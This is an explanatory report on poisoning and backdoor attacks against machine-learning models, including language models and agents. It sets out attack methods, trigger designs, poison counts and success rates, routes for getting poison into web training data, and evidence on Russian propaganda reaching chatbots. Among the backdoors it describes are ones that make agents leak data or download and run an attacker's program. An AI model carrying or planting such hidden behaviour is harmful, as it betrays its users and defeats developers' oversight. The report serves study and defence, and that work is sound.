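# Data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors in machine-learning models, and the tests that look for them

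## What are data poisoning, model poisoning and backdoors?

Data poisoning and model poisoning are attacks that corrupt a machine-learning model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters some of the examples the model learns from. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself or a ready-made part of it. Either attack can create a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a sentence. The model works normally on other inputs. Some researchers call a backdoor a Trojan.

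*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008 and backdoors in image classifiers in 2017. Poisoning is difficult outside the laboratory because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases in the taxonomy are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from outside input after release.

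### Training, weights and suppliers

Most of the cases below involve neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its designers first choose the architecture, which is the number of layers of calculation and how they connect. Training then sets the weights. A program repeatedly feeds the network labelled examples (such as a photograph labelled "stop sign"), measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. Nobody writes a rule for recognising stop signs, and it is very hard to work one out from the finished weights.

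Developers keep some examples out of training so they can test whether it worked. The network's accuracy on this held-out test data is a good estimate of its accuracy on new inputs only if those inputs resemble the held-out examples.

Few developers do all of this themselves. Training is expensive, so many take a pre-trained model from someone else and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. The training data often come from outside too. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for efficient training, and developers scrape that much text from the web. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public repository Hugging Face hosts over 100,000 datasets and that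 its top four models account for more than 250 million downloads. If one of those models were corrupted, it would end up in many products. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes it as impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it depends on.

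### What the attacker controls and what the attacker wants

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can control. This may be a share of the training examples, the model (through its weights or through updates that someone else merges into it), or the source code of the training algorithm, including its random-number generator. An attacker with access to the model's design can also build a backdoor into its architecture. Some attackers can submit training examples but cannot choose their labels, and attacks under this restriction are called clean-label poisoning. Malware detection is a natural setting for it because anyone can upload a file to a scanning service, but antivirus software assigns the label.

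The taxonomy also sorts attacks by aim.

| Aim | NIST's name | Inputs that go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Availability poisoning | Most or all | Spam padded with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter starts to block legitimate mail |
| One chosen error | Targeted poisoning | A few that the attacker picked in advance | One particular malicious file passes as harmless |
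| A backdoor | Backdoor poisoning | Any that contain the trigger | Stop signs with a sticker on them come out as speed limits |

General damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, but a single chosen error or a backdoor barely changes them. A backdoor works only if its trigger appears in the input once the model is in use. Somebody usually has to put it there, but Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks in which the trigger already occurs in ordinary inputs, such as any text that discusses politics, so the attacker only has to wait. Vassilev and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

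NIST lists model poisoning as a fourth class beside the three in the table, which can be confusing because model poisoning is a kind of access and can serve any of those aims. The term also has several meanings. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced it for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. A malicious participant can send an update that replaces the shared model with one that is equally accurate on the main task but has a backdoor. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes much the same threat, and notes that a participant can produce the malicious update by poisoning a local dataset. The same attack can therefore be data poisoning on the participant's machine and model poisoning from the server's point of view.

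Article 15 of the EU's AI Act uses "model poisoning" to mean manipulating pre-trained components used in training, and "data poisoning" to mean manipulating the training dataset. Fendley and colleagues instead use "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

In this report, data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Model poisoning means corrupting a model through its weights, its architecture, the updates merged into it or a pre-trained component, rather than through the user's own training data.

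Adversarial examples and prompt injection are easy to confuse with these attacks. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. It exploits weaknesses that nobody planted, so it works on honestly trained models. Prompt injection inserts instructions into the text that a language model reads while in use, and it leaves the weights unchanged. In practice, a trigger can be hard to distinguish from an adversarial example. Reese and colleagues point out that a patch that makes a classifier fail could be either one, and that a badly trained model may also misread one class consistently. Although they hardened their test models against adversarial examples and kept accuracy high, false alarms of this kind persisted throughout the programme.

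### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor in a language model as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the weights and $T$ the trigger. The left-hand side is the probability that the model produces $y$ when given $x$. Outputs follow the baseline distribution $p^b$ when the trigger is absent and the target distribution $p^t$, which the attacker chose, when it is present. The same weights compute both branches, so there is no separate malicious code to find and delete.

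In "$T \in x$", the trigger $T$ can be a condition as well as a fixed pattern. In some of the TrojAI image models, a coloured polygon changed the answer only when it was on an object of one class. To teach a network this restriction, Reese and colleagues also pasted the polygon onto objects of other classes in the training data and left those labels correct. Other triggers worked only in a certain part of the image or only in a certain colour, and some were a tint over the whole picture, like a photo filter.

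The idea that a backdoor activates only if its full trigger is present is also an idealisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested backdoored models with random fragments of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor roughly half the time. Llama models with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. They found no clear pattern by model size.

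### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Fendley and colleagues define it as an average over test examples, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(y_i,\, M(\tau(x_i))\big)
$$

where $\tau$ inserts the trigger into input $x_i$, $M$ is the poisoned model, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $F$ scores success. In a targeted attack, $F$ is 1 when the model gives the attacker's chosen label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. For generated text $F$ can take values in between, such as a score for how insulting the output is.

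Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model gets right. The false trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs that produce the target behaviour.

Suppose a tester runs a sign-reading network on 1,000 ordinary photographs, 300 of them stop signs. The network labels 900 photographs correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The tester then adds the trigger, a sticker, to 200 more stop signs, and the network labels 186 of them as speed limits, for an attack success rate of 93%. It also labels three of the 300 stop signs without stickers as speed limits, so the false trigger rate on stop signs is 1%. These figures mean little without a comparison to a network that has no backdoor. If that network also labels three of the 300 as speed limits, those errors are ordinary mistakes. If it labels 10 of the 200 stickered signs as speed limits, five of the 93 percentage points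 would have occurred without the backdoor. Someone who does not know the trigger can compute only the clean accuracy.

Some backdoors rarely fire on ordinary queries. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoors that make language-model agents leak data through their tools, using 1,000 triggered and 5,000 ordinary queries for each set-up. Backdoors with one-word triggers fired on 0.8 to 1.2% of the ordinary queries. With two- or three-word triggers, the rate fell to 0.3% or less, and the average attack success rate was above 96%. At 0.3%, a person reading the answers to 5,000 ordinary queries would find about 15 affected by the backdoor.

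The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has poisoned. It can mislead for language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a finding that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as these models grow. Persistence is the attack success rate after someone has changed the model, for instance by fine-tuning it. The field has no settled measure of how well a backdoor hides. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compared several measures for image classifiers and found that attacks that are inconspicuous by one measure are often conspicuous by another.

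### BadNets, the founding case

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* considers a user who cannot afford to train a network and pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights, and accepts them if their accuracy on a held-out dataset reaches a threshold. The trainer is malicious and may do anything during training, but cannot change the architecture and never sees the held-out data.

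A trainer who could change the network's architecture could simply attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Gu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network could both classify images and respond to the trigger through its weights alone. A first experiment on handwritten digits suggested that it could. Their trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of the image, and they tried all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of images with the trigger did not receive the attacker's chosen label.

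The better-known experiment used traffic signs. The clean network was a standard object detector trained on 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Gu and colleagues used three triggers, a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted a trigger onto copies of training images, scaled in proportion to the sign, changed the "stop" labels to "speed limit", and trained on the result.

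| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues consider the backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images comparable to that of the honestly trained network, and conclude that the backdoored networks would pass validation. But the average doesn't show that the bomb network lost 12 points on speed-limit signs. A user who required a 90% average would have rejected both the bomb and the yellow-square networks, but would first have needed to know that 90% was attainable.

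In a second version of the attack, a yellow square made the network assign any sign to a random wrong class. Accuracy on images with the square fell to 1.3%. The network trained on clean data scored 82.0% on the same kind of images, so the square itself accounts for only a small part of the drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph, but it showed that a physical trigger could activate a backdoor trained with digitally pasted ones.

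The next experiment tested whether the backdoor would survive reuse. In this scenario, a second user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. Following common practice, the user keeps the early layers, which extract shapes and colours, and retrains the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a US network without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor therefore survived in a weakened form. It still caused errors on signs with the trigger, but the attacker no longer chose which wrong answer the network gave.

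The reason lay in the layers that the second user had kept. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last of these layers that became active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons fired on triggered Swedish signs. An attacker can exploit this before publishing the model by increasing the neurons' input weights. When Gu and colleagues multiplied those weights by 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs dropped to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honestly trained network, which is the 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%. The researchers did not try retraining the whole network, which could have changed the kept layers too.

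By the definitions above, the malicious trainer used data poisoning, but the Swedish developer is a victim of model poisoning, through a pre-trained component. Gu and colleagues examined how easily such a component could reach a developer through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pre-trained models. Users were supposed to be able to verify each download against a published hash (a short fingerprint of a file). Twenty-two of the entries the Zoo linked to had no hash. One popular model's hash did not match its file, probably because of an innocent oversight, and none of the 24 comments under the model mentioned the mismatch.

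## How do poisoned training examples change a model?

The training program uses a poisoned example like any other, adjusting the model's weights slightly to bring the model's answer closer to the label. Training on a stop sign with a sticker and the label "speed limit" therefore makes the model more likely to classify signs with stickers as speed limits. Clean examples do little to counteract this because almost none of them has a sticker, so a large network can fit both kinds of example at once.

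An attacker who plants training examples does not control the rest of the data or the training process. They have to pick examples that will produce the behaviour they want in a model that does not exist yet.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, write the attacker's task as two optimisation problems, one nested in the other. For an attacker who wants one photograph $x_t$ to receive the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, they are, in slightly simplified notation,

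$$
P^{*} = \underset{P}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^{*}(P)\big),
\qquad
\theta^{*}(P) = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(C \cup P;\, \theta\big)
$$

Here $C$ is the clean training data, $P$ the poisoned examples and $\theta$ the weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's answers are from the given labels, and "argmin" means the choice that makes the loss smallest. The first equation is the attacker's search for poisoned examples that cause the trained model to give the wrong answer on $x_t$. The second is the victim's ordinary training run on the mixed data. The attacker influences $\theta$ only through $P$.

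An attacker with a different aim only has to change $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. For a backdoor, it would be the average loss over many inputs that contain the trigger, each paired with the attacker's label. For general damage, the attacker maximises the model's loss on clean data. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) studies general damage to logistic regression, a simple classifier, when the attacker can choose the features of the poisoned points but their labels are fixed in advance. Biggio and colleagues posed the general-damage problem for support vector machines in 2012.

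The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the obvious solution, in which the attacker repeatedly trains a model on the current poison and then adjusts the poison to do more harm. This is impractical for a deep network because each repetition requires a full training run, and to adjust even one pixel the attacker would have to trace its influence through every step of that run. In Huang and colleagues' setting, a run had roughly 100,000 steps. Earlier researchers had tried shorter versions of this method on deep networks without success, and some concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learning methods.

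Huang and colleagues found that looking two training steps ahead was enough. They did not know a victim model's random starting weights, so they averaged the effect over 24 networks at different stages of training and gave each network fresh random weights when it finished. Crafting 500 poisoned images took about six hours on a graphics processor. The images also worked against models that Google's Cloud AutoML service had trained with settings hidden from the researchers.

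Many attackers don't solve the outer problem. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues just pasted a trigger onto images and changed the labels. Optimisation is worth the effort when the attacker cannot choose the labels or when someone will look at the data.

### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who checks the training set can spot a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, removed that clue. Suppose that the attacker wants one particular photograph of a fish, $t$, to come out as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, $b$, and alters it slightly to obtain the poison $p$:

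$$
p = \underset{x}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2
$$

The function $f$ gives the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of features that the last layer uses to choose a class. The first term is small when the altered picture has nearly the same features as the fish. The second term is small when the altered picture's pixels stay close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A reviewer sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". Training then shifts the boundary between the classes until the altered picture is on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too because its features are almost identical.

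To test this, Shafahi and colleagues took a network already trained on a large image collection and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They repeated the attack 1,099 times with a different target each time. A single poisoned image was enough every time, and the network's accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The attack always worked partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it was bound to fit whatever images it was given. The attacker needed to know the network's weights to compute $f$, but did not need to know the rest of the training data.

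Retraining all the layers makes the attack much harder. The early layers then adjust too and learn to give the poison ordinary dog features again, so its features no longer match those of the target fish. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by overlaying a faint copy of the target on each of about 50 poisoned images, with success rates of up to 60%. Their network still began from pre-trained weights. Two years later, *MetaPoison* was the first to show clean-label poisoning of a network trained from scratch.

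These attacks change the model's answer for one chosen picture and use no trigger. They matter for backdoors because they show that training data can be unsafe even when every label is correct.

### Poison without the target behaviour

A reviewer of the dog pictures could look for the wrong answer in the data if the attacker had put it there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt even though neither sequence appeared in the training text. They presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations under the name "indirect data poisoning".

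The method relies on the gradient. If two different texts push the weights in the same direction, training on one has much the same effect as training on the other. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore searched for a poisoned text $x^{(p)}$ that maximises

$$
\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L^{(s)},\ \nabla_\theta L^{(p)}\big(x^{(p)}\big)\Big)
$$

The first gradient gives the direction in which training on the secret prompt and response would push a model's weights, and the second gives the direction for the poison. Their cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same. The researchers computed these gradients on their own model, scattered the resulting texts through a new dataset, and trained other models on it from scratch.

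The trained models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion weights, and less than 0.005% of their training tokens were poisoned. The researchers measured success by how often the secret response's tokens appeared among the model's most likely next tokens. A random token has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. For the largest model, the probability of such a good match without training on the poisoned data was about $10^{-55}$. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

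The method has limits as an attack. The poisoner must know how the victim's model splits text into tokens, and must first train a language model to craft the poison. The crafted texts are incoherent, and a standard quality filter rejected all of them. The secret responses were also random tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can plant a harmful behaviour. Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method as a defence, to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it.

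### Is it the number or the share that counts?

Until recently, researchers usually stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so if an attack needed a fixed share, poisoning a larger model would take more documents and be harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the required share is fixed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

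The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a widely used rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination with three different random seeds, producing 72 models.

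The target behaviour was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with a stretch of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure the result, Souly and colleagues had each model continue a piece of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two continuations. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$
\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)
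$$

A perplexity of 10 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent text. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly degraded by then.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-weight model was as vulnerable as the smallest, which had 600 million weights, with no clear difference from being trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the larger model's training data and 0.0035% of the smaller one's. The backdoors also emerged at similar points in training, after the models had processed similar numbers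 of poisoned documents.

Training dozens of models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues next resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies saved during training. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. It also depended a little on how the poison was distributed. Training programs process examples in batches and adjust the weights once per batch, and when the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the association.

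The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the attack. In one Pythia experiment, the backdoor was strong after four batches made up entirely of poison, or about 4,000 sequences at 1,024 per batch, although packing poison this densely is inefficient for the attacker. The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, but the finding that the number barely grows with the amount of clean data carries over to other behaviours.

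The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three made-up Latin words followed them. Varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They also planted the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes tested. In curves fitted to these results, the required number of poisoned examples grows very slowly, roughly as $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. The researchers warn that small changes to the data produce different equations, so the exact form means little. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, had a much larger effect. Lowering it from the highest setting to the lowest raised the requirement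 from 20 poisoned examples to 90.

### From gibberish to harmful behaviour

Gibberish and German are convenient for experiments because they are easy to recognise in the output of a model that has only just learned to continue text. A backdoor that makes a model help with a crime is much harder to study at that stage, because a model without safety training will often continue a harmful text even without the trigger. The harmful behaviour counts as a backdoor only after the developer has taught the model to refuse, and Souly and colleagues did not take their pretraining experiments that far. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted web text to a finished product. Their results also do not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a more complicated behaviour, or to poison a model much larger than 13 billion weights.

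Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) have since followed a harmful backdoor through the whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They poisoned only the first stage, pretraining. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

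Two triggers gave very different results. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could appear in a user's own request. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in each case. Hu and colleagues gave the finished agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command.

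| Model size | Rare characters | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These figures are for poison that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how software behaves. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger worked much less well, reaching 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of responses but not information presented as fact.

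These experiments used far more poison than the gibberish experiments. At the lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005% of tokens or 2,500 documents, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of tasks in a single run. The 0.1% rate is 200 times that, or about 500,000 documents. They did not try the more effective file-path trigger at lower rates, so the number of documents that a practical attack of this kind would need is unknown. It could be far below 500,000, but the experiment gives no evidence that it is near 250.

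### Damage to the model as a whole

A backdoor needs a certain number of examples, but an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse faces a different calculation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much the perplexity of clean text rises when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens is poison. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the data included poison, and found that the relative damage approximately followed a power law:

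$$
\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}
$$

The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and the length of training. This was unexpected because the damage should grow as $\varepsilon^2$ if ideal training ends at the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss. A little poison moves the weights away from the bottom by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss there rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that any model satisfying these smoothness conditions generically gives $a = 2$, so a fractional exponent means that at least one condition fails.

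The explanation starts from data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of these examples during training keeps out poison but loses some of that information, while counting them in full keeps the information but lets the poison in. The best limit depends on how much poison there is, and this dependence produces fractional exponents.

They solved a simple version exactly, using linear regression with a parameter $q_\star$ that is smaller when extreme examples are more common. When the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is $q_\star/(q_\star+2)$. When there are many more examples than weights, it is $2 - 2/q_\star$. For $q_\star = 3$, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. Removing nine tenths of the poison would then cut the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 22 in the second, compared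 with 100 under the quadratic rule.

It is less certain how far the theory applies to language models. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a finite time has the same effect as the limit on extreme examples. They also used random corruption, at higher rates than most work on backdoors, and did not measure how well any backdoor worked. Their power law describes gradual damage to everything the model does, so it does not conflict with the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found for a single association that ordinary text hardly affects.

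### Does later training remove the poison?

A planted backdoor is not necessarily permanent. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences against poisoning, describes effective removal of a learned backdoor as an unsolved problem, but experiments give more reason for optimism, at least for simple backdoors.

| Work | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger, Pythia | More pretraining | A success rate that fell slowly |
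| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger, GPT-3.5-turbo | 100 German questions with English answers | Success rate below 30% |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger, Llama | 100,000 ordinary examples | Almost nothing |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one brand, 1.3 billion weights | Instruction tuning | A shift of 2.6 points, down from 19.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command after a file path, 4 billion weights | Full training as an agent | Success on 92.7% of tasks |

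In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of further training steps, so each step reduced it less than the one before. The speed of this decline also depended on how the researchers had introduced the poison, but with only three variants to compare, they did not try to explain why. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, which would suit an attacker because the backdoor became harder to set off by accident.

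The timing of the poison matters for the same reason. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly removed their effect. A hundred or more poisoned examples at the end worked well, unless the learning rate was already low.

Training directly against the target behaviour removed the backdoor fastest. The 100 German questions with English answers taught GPT-3.5-turbo not to reply in German, and similar training brought the rate in Pythia almost to zero. But a developer can do this only by guessing what the attacker planted, and can't tell when the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger.

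The last two rows of the table show opposite effects of model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to statements favouring that company. Before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, poison at 0.1% of tokens shifted this figure by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor.

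The difference may come from what the researchers planted. A preference between car makers has no trigger and affects ordinary answers, so ordinary instruction data can change it. A rule about one kind of file path applies only when such a path appears, so training examples that never mention one may leave the rule intact. This is only a guess, because the two projects also differed in model design, training data and how they measured success.

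Earlier evidence is also mixed. Souly and colleagues cite pretraining experiments from 2024 in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, but most backdoors that produced harmful answers did not. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of the same year, backdoors planted by fine-tuning could outlast safety training, especially in larger models. Clean training weakens some backdoors and leaves others nearly intact, and nobody can yet predict from the trigger and target behaviour alone which will persist.

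### Can attackers reach real training data?

In all of the language-model experiments above, researchers poisoned their own datasets, but an outside attacker has to get poison into someone else's. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues described two cheap ways to do this, which *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) calls split-view and frontrunning attacks. A split-view attack exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the files. Some of the listed domains expire, and whoever buys them controls what later users of the dataset download from them. A frontrunning attack exploits the regular snapshots that Wikipedia publishes. An attacker who edits a page just before a snapshot can get the text into the dataset even if a volunteer editor reverts the edit minutes later.

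According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia this way. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models, and well above the rates in most of the experiments.

Graf and colleagues looked beyond Wikipedia to the comment sections of ordinary websites. They used 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to estimate the chance that a comment posted on a randomly chosen page would end up in a training set.

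| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the dataset's filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages and tested the posting itself only on sites they ran on their own computers, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators or many of the defences websites use against automated posts. They also followed only one open dataset's filtering rules.

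The figure of 250 also comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words of readable English. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would create a backdoor. The brand-preference experiments suggest that small amounts of readable text can influence a model. At 0.001% of tokens, the shift in the model with 1.3 billion weights was 11.2 points, but it shrank to 2.3 points after instruction tuning.

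Evidence about attackers outside the laboratory is much weaker. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. The Project found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were aimed at software. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false stories so that large language models (LLMs) will repeat them.

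PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found false claims from the network in more than 33% of their answers. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a smaller check in which journalists at the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, which named the network as a source in only two cases.

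A citation, however, usually means that the chatbot found the article by searching the web after receiving the question. That is a problem, but it is not data poisoning, because the model's weights stay the same and the false claim can disappear from its answers as soon as the search stops returning the page. The most detailed evidence points to search. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states. The share was only 4.0% for answers in Latvian and 9.8% for those in English. The researchers attribute these differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

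GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) offers a similar explanation. In that test, two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers, on subjects with so little mainstream coverage that a search could return little else. None of this rules out an effect on training as well. To demonstrate one, investigators would have to find the claims in a model's answers with web search switched off, then show that they came from the network's articles rather than other sources making the same claims.

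Press reports sometimes cite Souly and colleagues to fill this gap. The Centrum.cz article, for example, says 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model of any size. In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger, which is very different from getting them to assert a political claim that thousands of other documents contradict.

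*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a public campaign, Poison Fountain, that asks website owners to hide links to a supply of faulty program code so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. The campaign's stated aim is to damage AI models in general, so its chances depend on how large a share of the training data the faulty code makes up after filtering, rather than on the near-constant number of documents. It is not known how many websites are taking part or whether the campaign has affected any model.

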